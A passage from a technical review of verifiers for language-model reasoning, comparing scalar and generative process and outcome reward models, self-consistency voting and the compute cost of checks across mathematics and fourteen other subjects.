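With b = 0.1 and s² = 0.04, the error falls from 0.05 with one run to 0.02 with four and 0.0125 with sixteen, but it cannot fall below 0.01. Kwok and colleagues explain their shrinking gains this way, saying that the verifier repeated the same mistakes on harder examples. Repetition helped more in a test on robot videos, where accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.4% with eight evaluations and then levelled off.

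Having the verifier assess different criteria may help more than repeating the same evaluation. Using the three criteria together, which cover whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output was right and whether its logs contain signs of failure, worked better than running a single evaluation sixteen times. Better reasoning helps too. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini only supplied the score probabilities, one evaluation reached 80.1%, more than Gemini reached with any of the changes in the table.

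A verifier can also use more computation by making more comparisons. Kwok and colleagues collected 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks, where an attempt picked at random succeeded 52.6% of the time. Their method compares each attempt with two others, then compares every attempt with the leaders. Most of the benefit came from the version with the fewest comparisons, 2,570 in total, whose chosen attempts succeeded 65.8% of the time. The success rate was 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons, and comparing every pair, which took 13,111, gave 67.4%.

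The study's step-level results are the closest to how a PRM is used. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and the verifier picks one. As the number of proposals rose from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. But extra proposals add generator compute as well as checking. The experiment shows that the verifier can choose between actions, but not that it judges a given action better when it computes more.

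With all the changes combined, the verifier chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier captured a little over a third of the possible gain. The result is still notable because the verifier is much older than the model it was checking.

### Criticism that the generator can use

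Zhao and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM as a critic whose comments on rejected steps guide the generator's next attempt. They ran three rounds of revision with two generators, Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over both generators and all four sets.

| Source of the criticism | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
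|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 45.7 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 45.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The results with the other two critics show that extra rounds of revision are not enough. Three rounds of self-criticism raised the generators' scores by 0.4 points, compared with 5.8 for three rounds with GenPRM, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended a point lower. Written criticism isn't enough either, because the R1-Distill model also wrote comments and added only 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM from the same series of models, so the difference is probably due to GenPRM's training as a verifier.

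About 70% of GenPRM's gain came in the first round. Later rounds didn't help on every benchmark. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 34.5% to 36.5% after one round, then fell to 34.9%. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the same model kept improving, from 51.6% to 62.7%.

A score alone can't provide such comments, though the verdict-only model compared with StepWiser improved solutions just by marking which chunks to rewrite. To find out how much the explanation adds, researchers could give the generator only the positions of the steps that GenPRM rejects, without its comments. Each round of criticism also uses generator compute on a new solution. That compute could have produced more first attempts instead, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that revision is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

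## Comparisons at equal total cost

GenPRM gains accuracy from checking each solution eight times, but this does not show whether the checks are a better use of computation than generating more solutions and taking a vote. A chart of accuracy against the number of solutions leaves out the computation used for checking, so a solution with 32 written checks counts the same as a solution with none.

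Leaving out the cost of checking can overstate savings substantially. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap model answers GSM8K problems and an expensive one takes over if a check fails. Using the expensive model for every problem cost 2.19 times as much as this system, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of checking is left out.

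### What a written check costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple way to count. Assume that one model writes both the solutions and the checks, so that the cost depends only on the number of tokens. If the model writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

C = S(1 + λV)

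Generating 16 solutions and checking each one 8 times, with checks twice as long as solutions, takes as much compute as generating 16 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 272 solutions. A fair comparison therefore gives self-consistency 272 solutions, not 16.

With 32 checks per solution, GenRM needed only 5 solutions to match what a scalar verifier achieved with 32 solutions. By the formula, if each check were as long as a solution and one model had written both, generating and checking those 5 solutions would have taken as much compute as generating 165. The actual compute was probably lower, since a small Gemma model checked solutions written by Gemini.

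Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 for their trained verifiers because they allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check. The real ratio may differ, since few solutions or checks stop exactly at the limit. The formula also leaves out the compute used to read the solution before checking it.

### More solutions or more checks

In the main experiment by Singhi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned on checks by GPT-4o, verified them. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions but 8 times as much computation when the checks are included. It needed 128 times as much computation to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

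The figure of 128 comes from the far end of the chart. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The largest generative setup used 256 solutions with 32 checks each, which by the formula requires 16,640 units of compute, 130 times as much as self-consistency with 128 solutions. The generative verifier outperformed self-consistency only after extra votes had stopped improving self-consistency's results.

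The pattern was the same for other models and tasks:

| Model | Test | Computation to match self-consistency | Computation for the reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
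| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The GPQA test had 64 problems, so a 2.5% gain is one or two problems. The compute requirements are more informative, and they were lowest for QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length.

The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, checking each solution 32 times improved on self-consistency by up to 30%. This is a relative gain, so the same difference in percentage points looks bigger on hard problems, where scores start lower. Going from 10% to 13% is a 30% gain, while going from 90% to 93% is only about 3%. Still, the near doubling on AIME also suggests that hard problems benefit more, and that verifier was trained only on MATH.

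A better verifier also needs less compute. The fine-tuned Llama matched the accuracy of the same model used with only a prompt, with up to 16 times less computation. In most cases the system needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, so individual checks must have been noisy. If one or two good checks were enough, generative verification would become worthwhile at a much lower compute budget.

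### How to divide a larger budget

Once a budget is big enough for checks to help, somebody has to decide how many to buy. Singhi and colleagues found the best mix at each budget and fitted curves to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B,

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With 100 times the budget, a system should write about 14 times as many solutions and check each about 6 times as often. The exponent for solutions was also larger for the other two models, and the researchers advise growing solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks. (That is a ratio of exponents, so the gap in actual numbers widens as the budget grows.)

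Both numbers have to grow because an imperfect verifier limits what extra solutions can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit for a system that picks at random among the solutions its verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that a solution is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right solution, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As the number of solutions grows, accuracy on the problem approaches

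p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the limit is 66%, however many solutions the generator produces. If better checking halves f, the limit rises to 79%.

Whether repeated checks lower f depends on the task. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges, drawing a judge at random for each check and taking a majority vote. On GPQA, using nine checks instead of one reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 solutions per problem, raised accuracy by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, the extra checks had almost no effect, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

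The next table shows how many points, on average, each fixed rule for splitting compute fell short of the best split in hindsight. It covers both tasks, with each check using as much compute as a solution.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| The exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| A split planned from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

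The exponents did well on MATH-500, which has the kind of problems they were derived from, and less well on GPQA. In another of Iyengar's tests they lost 12 points, but there the system also had to choose a generator, which Singhi and colleagues never proposed their rule for. It chose one that needed too much compute for the smallest budgets.

### A small scalar verifier combined with a vote

Like self-consistency, a scalar verifier uses so little compute that nearly the whole budget can go to generating solutions. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It reads only the final write-up, because including the long reasoning before it made its judgement worse. They compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion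 parameters, on solutions to AIME 2025 problems generated by a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

| Work on 32 solutions | Operations | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing them | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Checking them with the scalar verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Checking each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | Not given |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | About 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

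The scalar verifier increases the number of operations by 2% and the running time by about 0.1%. One check by Heimdall takes more compute than generating the solution it checks.

Used alone, though, the scalar verifier often did worse than self-consistency. These are accuracies with 32 solutions per problem:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
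| Scalar verifier, best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Scalar verifier, weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Scalar verifier, pessimistic rule | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, and a larger pool offers more chances for a wrong solution to get that score. Suppose that one wrong solution in a hundred scores higher than any correct solution can. The chance that the pool contains at least one such solution is 15% with 16 wrong solutions and 47% with 64. Self-consistency is not misled by these high-scoring wrong solutions as long as they reach different answers, because each then gets only one vote.

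A scalar verifier sometimes beats self-consistency. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among eight solutions on 23 sets of problems. It averaged 72.7%, compared with 71.4% for self-consistency. A small pool gives fewer chances for a wrong solution to score highly by accident, and this PRM may also be better than others.

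The two hybrid methods use the verifier's scores without letting a single score decide. The weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer. The pessimistic rule, which comes from Heimdall's developers, averages them and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

value = average score − α · ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of solutions that reach the answer, N is the number of solutions in total, and α is 0.5. Suppose that 27 of 32 solutions reach one of these three answers, and the rest are scattered and score badly:

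| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Sum of scores | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.55 | 6.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 14 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 0.18 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Self-consistency returns B, the most common answer, and best-of-N returns C, the answer with the highest single score. Both hybrids return A.

Montgomery and colleagues then gave the hybrids and Heimdall the same total budget, with Heimdall also using the pessimistic rule. The hybrids won by up to 15.3 points, a much-quoted figure that applies when both systems have 13.8 minutes per problem. By the paper's timings, Heimdall's system can finish and check only one or two solutions in that time, while the scalar system finishes about 16, so Heimdall has little or no choice to make. With two more minutes per problem, Heimdall's system has time for about four solutions, and the hybrids' lead falls to 2.8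 points.

At equal numbers of operations, the hybrids led Heimdall by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. Heimdall moved ahead at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, if it checked each solution twice. With only one check per solution, it stayed behind even with 128 solutions. Small leads mean little here because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and 2.5 points is less than one problem.

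### Where the balance could shift

Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scalar verifier, which accounts for most of the 76-fold difference in the cost of one check. A generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote equally long checks would need roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations for 32 solutions, or 7% of the cost of writing them. If ρ is the verifier's size as a fraction of the generator's, the cost formula becomes

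C = S(1 + ρλV)

and a small ρ makes even 8 checks affordable. Whether so small a model could check as well as Heimdall is another matter. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, gives some reason for hope. Three frontier models judged steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps, so a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator.

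Checks can also be shorter than solutions. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o did as well checking a 4-billion-parameter model's work as solving the problems itself, and wrote 193 tokens per problem instead of 483. The 193 tokens can't include the smaller model's 64 solutions. With λ = 0.4 and models of equal size, the example with 16 solutions and 8 checks would use 67 units of compute instead of 272.

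A more basic limit is that self-consistency and both hybrids need answers that a program can match. Two proofs of a theorem rarely have the same text, and neither do two financial analyses. For finance questions, *PoTRE* (2026) had to use another language model to read all the candidates and decide which answer was the most common, so the vote itself required extra compute. Even when answers can be matched, voting can miss many correct ones that only a verifier can recover. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually found a right answer to 98% of a set of MATH problems, but the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 43%.

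The number of solutions that could be generated for the cost of one check also depends on how cost is measured. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists one comparison in which a generative reward model took 5 times as long as a scalar one, and another in which it wrote about 900 tokens while the scalar model wrote one. Prices also may not be proportional to computation. When Iyengar changed the ratio between a large model's cost per token and a small model's, a different rule performed best on programming problems. A comparison from early 2025 is therefore a weak guide to what checks cost with the models and prices of late 2026.

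Test-time compute can also go towards a larger token budget for the generator, instead of more solutions or checks. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) argues that tests of extra verification should include a baseline that gives the generator this larger budget from the start. This was the most important baseline in its own experiments. Neither Singhi's nor Montgomery's main comparison includes it.

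A system can also combine verifiers, using a cheap scorer for every case and an expensive one when the cheap one is unsure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on checking claims against documents. The combination was right 74.1% of the time at $2.92 per thousand claims, while the expensive model alone was right 73.8% of the time at $8.93. But the combination approved more false claims (19.2% against 14.1%). Sending claims to the expensive model at random worked just as well, so the cheap model's confidence evidently did not identify the claims that needed a second check.

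### How often to check a solution in progress

Singhi's and Montgomery's teams judged only finished solutions, so their comparisons don't count the generator compute a PRM can save by stopping a bad solution early. Stopping early requires more checks, which makes the number of steps between checks another setting to choose.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, studied this choice with scalar PRMs. Their search repeats four steps:

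1. The PRM scores the partial solutions, and the system keeps the best B.
2. The generator extends each of these by g − 1 steps with no check.
3. It then writes b different versions of the next step for each.
4. The new partial solutions go back to the PRM.

With g = 1 this is ordinary guided beam search. For a solution of L steps with T tokens each, the cost is approximately

C = 2B · (L/g) · [T · (g − 1 + b) · P_gen + b · P_ver]

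where P_gen and P_ver are the numbers of parameters in the generator and verifier. The last term charges a scalar check as if it were a single token, which is generous, since the PRM also has to read the new steps.

With B = 4, b = 4 and L = 12, checking at every step requires writing 192 steps and scoring 192 partial solutions. Checking at every third step reduces these to 96 and 64. Most of the saving comes from writing fewer steps, because the generator extends only the solutions kept at the last check.

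Fewer checks often improved accuracy as well. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, while checking every step reached 87.5% and took four times the computation. One reason may be that line breaks are poor points at which to judge an argument. Over half the time, a PRM's score changed by less than 1% of its range across two steps. But a weaker generator, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on MATH with a check at every step.

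Harder MATH problems also needed more frequent checks, but less frequent checks tended to do better on AIME, which is harder still. The researchers suggest that the PRM's step scores may be less reliable on AIME. When they used separate problems to choose the interval between checks for each difficulty level, the search solved 89.9% of MATH-500 with 128 solutions per problem, compared with 89.3% for ordinary beam search, which used more than twice as much computation.

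Chen and colleagues left out generative PRMs, citing Singhi's results on how much compute they use. The interval between checks should matter even more for these models. If each of the generator's steps were 50 tokens long and each check took 345 tokens, as with GenPRM, the 192 steps in the example would take 9,600 tokens to write and about 66,000 to check. Writing 96 steps and checking each once would halve both figures.

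GPRM, the generative PRM that also reads later steps, needs more extra tokens when it scores unfinished solutions. In best-of-8 selection the later steps already exist, and Zhang and colleagues found that including them increased token use by 15.9% and accuracy by 2.2 points. In a step-by-step search, the generator has to finish all eight candidate solutions before GPRM can score a single step. That increased token use by 71.7% and accuracy by 6.4 points. The version without later steps did not get an equal token budget, so it isn't clear that reading later steps was the best use of the extra tokens.

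Even with a scalar PRM, step-by-step search has trouble beating simply choosing among finished solutions. In the study by Cinquin and colleagues, best-of-8 generated 82 million tokens across the 23 problem sets. Guided beam search generated about 200 million and solved slightly fewer problems, 71.9% at best. A more elaborate tree search generated 894 million and solved 71.2%. The PRM's scores were less predictive early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.37 ten steps before the end and 0.5 near the end.

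Search can also favour steps that a PRM mistakenly scores too highly. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) reports that a small Phi model reached 66.4% on MATH-500 with step-by-step guidance and 65.8% with best-of-N. Adding a penalty for over-optimising the scores raised the guided search to 70.2%, with almost no extra running time. Part of the problem is therefore how the search uses the scores, and more verifier compute would not necessarily fix that.

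Work from 2026 increasingly runs checks only where they seem likely to matter. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a scalar PRM to estimate how reliable each of its scores is. A system that used these estimates to allocate computation was more accurate and needed up to a third fewer tokens. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) varied how readily a trained verifier intervenes. The agent solved 72.3% of tasks at 1.02 times the normal cost when the verifier intervened on 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when it intervened on every step. Training had apparently taught the verifier more about when to intervene than about which action to prefer.

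*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests its method against another way of judging each action by agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The new method uses 2.66 times as many tokens as this baseline, so the paper also tests the baseline with voting over three judgements, which makes token use roughly equal. Voting raised the baseline's score from 70.8 to 73.4, still well below the new method's 81.2.

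## The comparison across fourteen subject areas

Nearly all the experiments so far concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check and people have labelled the steps. In a study released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether the results hold elsewhere. They trained four kinds of verifier under one protocol and compared them on 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning did clearly better at judging whole solutions, but not when they judged step by step.

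### Four verifiers under one protocol

| | Scores without writing | Writes reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels for whole solutions | Scalar ORM | Generative ORM |
| Trained on labels for steps | Scalar PRM | Generative PRM |

The generative ORM, like GenRM, gives one verdict on the whole solution. The generative PRM follows the ThinkPRM recipe. It labels the steps in order, stops at the first one it labels incorrect, and then outputs a verdict on whether the solution is correct. Each generative model's score is the probability of a "Yes" verdict, averaged over 16 checks in mathematics and 10 in the other tests. The scalar PRM's score for a solution is its lowest step score.

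Within each test, all four verifiers started from the same base model. The mathematics tests used R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourteen-subject comparison mainly used one with 14 billion. The overall pattern across subjects was the same with two smaller base models, including Qwen3-8B, which is not an R1-Distill model.

For mathematics, the team trained on PRM800K's human labels. For the wider comparison, it used the *VersaPRM* data, whose step labels come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The ORMs' labels came from the answer key instead. To train the generative verifiers, the team had QwQ-32B write four checks of each solution and kept those whose verdicts agreed with the labels.

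The main test used 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions, each with ten answer options, and solutions from five generators. The team also tested the trained verifiers on GPQA-Diamond (science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law).

### Mathematics first

The mathematics results mostly agree with earlier work. The scalar PRM did better than the scalar ORM. The 1.5-billion-parameter scalar ORM chose worse answers than self-consistency. The generative verifiers chose better answers than the scalar ones.

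In mathematics, with human step labels, the generative ORM was already slightly better than the generative PRM at choosing among 16 solutions. It was also better on most of ProcessBench, where the task was to predict whether the final answer was right, and its lead was larger on the two Olympiad-level sets. With only a few checks per solution, the generative PRM sometimes did worse than even the scalar models.

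The ORMs also learned from those human labels, though they got only one label per solution. In the mathematics training data, a solution counted as correct only if people had accepted every step, whatever its final answer.

### The other subjects

The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro when each verifier chose among 16 solutions, using the 14-billion-parameter base. The bottom row is the average of the five rows above it.

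| Generator | Self-consistency | Scalar ORM | Scalar PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

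The generative ORM performs best with every generator, and its average lead over the scalar ORM is 3.6 points. The team reports that the generative ORM did not do notably worse than the others in any subject. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because the comparison uses more than 2,000 questions and, for this base model, averages the results of five training runs.

Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive", which is fair compared with the generative ORM but too harsh compared with the two scalar models. With 16 solutions, it ties with the scalar models on average and beats both when Gemma or the largest Llama model writes the solutions. It lags with fewer solutions, averaging 60.9% with four, compared with 62.1% for the scalar PRM.

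Tuning doesn't explain the generative PRM's weak result, since changing the learning rate or the number of trained parameters moved its accuracy by about 0.3 points at most.

In medicine and law, both generative verifiers clearly beat both scalar ones, although none of the four had trained on these exams. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and was about level with it on Gemma's. The team left out the other three generators, whose accuracy on these exams was very poor even compared with guessing. The subjects were not new to the verifiers, because MMLU-Pro includes law and health questions, but the results are still evidence that generative PRMs generalise better than scalar ones.

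Generative verifiers also needed less data. When the team trained a separate verifier for each subject on only that subject's questions, the scalar models lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. Some subjects had very few training questions, with 81 for history and 110 for computer science. However, the generative models also learned from QwQ's written checks, which the scalar models did not have.

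### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Reasoning models often make an error and then correct it, but step labels usually stop at the first error, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. To see how verifiers handle this, Lee and colleagues tested them on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, 15.3% of the total. They counted a verifier as correct when it accepted such a solution.

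Both PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse. The team suggests that larger PRMs follow the assumption behind their training more closely.

Many of these solutions may not be recoveries. They appear to be the same 521 solutions that Zhang's team used to test whether PRMs notice a faulty step when the final answer is right. The marble solution, which cancels the 6s in 16/64, never corrects its mistake. A PRM that rejects it fails Lee's test, where the aim is to pick right answers, but passes Zhang's, where the aim is to find bad reasoning.

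Every solution in Lee's test reaches the right answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The team did check whether the ORMs had memorised which answers go with which questions. When it replaced all the steps before the last with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' scores fell sharply, so those scores depend on the reasoning.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. It compares solutions with no mistakes to solutions with a mistake that is later corrected, and all of them reach the right answer. The table shows how often three scalar PRMs accepted each kind.

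| Scalar PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

PRMs reject real recoveries, but how often they do so varies widely. These PRMs are all scalar, so the problem is not specific to generative PRMs.

The researchers also showed that different labels can reduce the problem. Under their rules, a later step is wrong if it builds on the mistake, but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. In the apple problem, suppose the solution contains 48 − 18 = 32, then 32 ÷ 2 = 16, and then the correction 30 ÷ 2 = 15. The division of 32 is labelled wrong and the correction is labelled right. A 7-billion-parameter scalar PRM trained on such labels picked a correct solution to 81.6% of MATH-500 problems from 64 attempts at each, compared with 77.8% for the next best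 PRM.

They scored each solution by its last step, so a low score on a middle step did not lower the solution's score. Lee's team also tried last-step scoring, which did slightly worse on the Llama-3.1-8B solutions than using the minimum step score (64.2% against 64.9%). The team had not trained its PRM on steps after an error, so the PRM had not learned to recognise a correction.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a scalar PRM that estimates the chance that a step repairs an earlier error. Removing this estimate lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in guided search but by only 0.8 points in best-of-N. The same experiments support part of Lee's conclusion. A version trained only on outcome labels did almost as well as the full model in best-of-N (74.2% against 74.4%), but it scored only 56.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.8 for the full model. Outcome labels may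 therefore be enough for choosing an answer even when they are not enough for locating an error.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) still follows the older convention of treating every step after the first error as incorrect, on the grounds that later steps inherit the error and have no well-defined correctness of their own.

### Many steps, many chances to be wrong

A PRM that rejects a solution as soon as it rejects one step has more chances of a false alarm on a longer solution. If it wrongly rejects each sound step with probability 2%, independently of the others, then

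P(a sound solution of T steps is rejected) = 1 − 0.98ᵀ

This is 18% for 10 steps and 64% for 50. An ORM scores each solution only once, regardless of its length, though longer solutions may also be harder for it to score accurately.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about the PRM's error. They compare the logarithm of its score for a solution with the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. If Δ is the difference, then

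average of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the errors per step. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how much nearby errors can cancel. With σ² = 0.04, k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for 10 steps and 1.0 for 50. The score is typically off by a factor of at least 1.6 for the shorter solution and 2.7 for the longer one. For a generative PRM that writes one check, sampling adds variance τ² to each step, and the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) · T.

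The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives a limit that does not depend on solution length. But it assumes that the random part of an ORM's error stays within a fixed limit at any length, so the conclusion largely restates the assumption. It also gives no reason why the systematic part of the error should stay small.

The theorems make two further assumptions that do not match the experiments. The proofs assume that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was too, which rules out solutions that recover from a mistake. They also multiply the step scores, whereas in the experiments the scalar PRM used the minimum and the generative PRM gave a separate final verdict. A larger error in the score also does not always lead to a worse choice of solution. If all the solutions to a problem have about the same length and their scores are too low by similar amounts, their ranking does not change.

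Another theorem covers the average of many checks, which is closer to what the team used. Under an extra condition on how much the checks vary, the error still grows with length. But if the individual checks are unbiased on the logarithmic scale, their average is too high, so the theorem doesn't explain why a PRM would reject long solutions that are sound.

The experiments partly support the length explanation. The team grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, with one or two steps in the shortest group and 14 to 162 in the longest. Both PRMs got considerably worse relative to the ORMs as solutions grew longer. The team also correlated the average number of steps in each subject with how much each verifier improved on self-consistency.

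| Verifier | Correlation with solution length |
|---|---|
| Scalar ORM | 0.316 |
| Scalar PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 in either direction could easily be chance, and only the generative PRM's correlation is stronger than that. The scalar PRM's correlation is close to zero, although the theorem applies to it too.

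PRMs can also miss errors rather than raise false alarms. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested a PRM800K-trained verifier on mathematical proofs. The verifier accepted about 79% of them, although only 30% were correct. When it chose among 16 attempts, it picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time, barely better than the 32.4% expected from a random choice. False alarms cannot be this verifier's main problem, so a theory that explains PRM failures by false alarms doesn't cover every PRM.

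### Training checks that the filter removes

As with ThinkPRM, a check for the generative PRM has to match every step label up to the first error, so checks of long solutions are less likely to pass. If QwQ's verdict matches each label 95% of the time, a check of 4 correct steps passes 81% of the time and a check of 20 passes 36% of the time. A check for the ORM has to match only one label.

Across the 14 subjects, filtering kept 51.1% of the checks for the generative ORM but only 28.0% for the generative PRM. In engineering, it kept 13.5% of the PRM's checks. The PRM therefore trained mostly on short solutions and was then used to judge long ones.

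The team measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of steps that solutions would have to gain or lose for the training lengths to match the test lengths. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM's training data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's, which reached 12.7 in engineering. In mathematics, filtering instead brought the PRM's training data closer to the test data.

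The generative PRM's gain over self-consistency also tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger mismatch (correlation −0.625). But the mismatch tends to be large where solutions are long, so comparing subjects can't show whether the PRM does worse on long solutions in general or only because its training data included so few of them.

The team then tried to repair the training data directly. The figures below are for 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B.

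| Generative PRM's training data | Checks kept | Length mismatch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 3.1 | 64.3% |
| Looser filter | 45.5% | 2.0 | 64.8% |
| New step labels | 44.0% | 3.3 | 64.8% |

The looser filter removed a third of the length mismatch but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, leaving the PRM more than 5 points behind the generative ORM. This is evidence against length mismatch as the main cause, but it is not conclusive. The looser filter may also have made the checks less accurate, because it no longer required them to find the same first error as the labels. Khalifa and colleagues had found that a filter based on final answers produced a much worse PRM in mathematics.

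Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the new labels, which replaced about 60% of the old ones. The new labels improved the generative PRM by the same 0.6 points and the scalar PRM by 1.0 point, even though the length mismatch grew slightly.

### Wrong labels, added on purpose

Label errors are another possible cause, since *VersaPRM* estimates that only about 75% of its solutions had correct labels. Lee and colleagues tested this in mathematics by randomly flipping some of PRM800K's human labels. They varied both how many training examples contained flipped labels and how many labels they flipped in each.

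The scalar PRM got much worse as label noise increased, while the generative PRM was more robust. The paper relates this to a finding that random label noise can act as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Consensus filtering may also have helped, if the flipped labels went through it, because a sound check would disagree with a flipped label and be discarded.

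This makes the generative PRM's poor result across subjects harder to attribute to noise alone. But the 70-billion-parameter model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because its labelling prompt included the right answer and an instruction to reject any step that was hard to verify, off-topic or at odds with that answer. If QwQ makes some of the same mistakes, consensus filtering will keep them.

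### An uneven match between outcome and step labels

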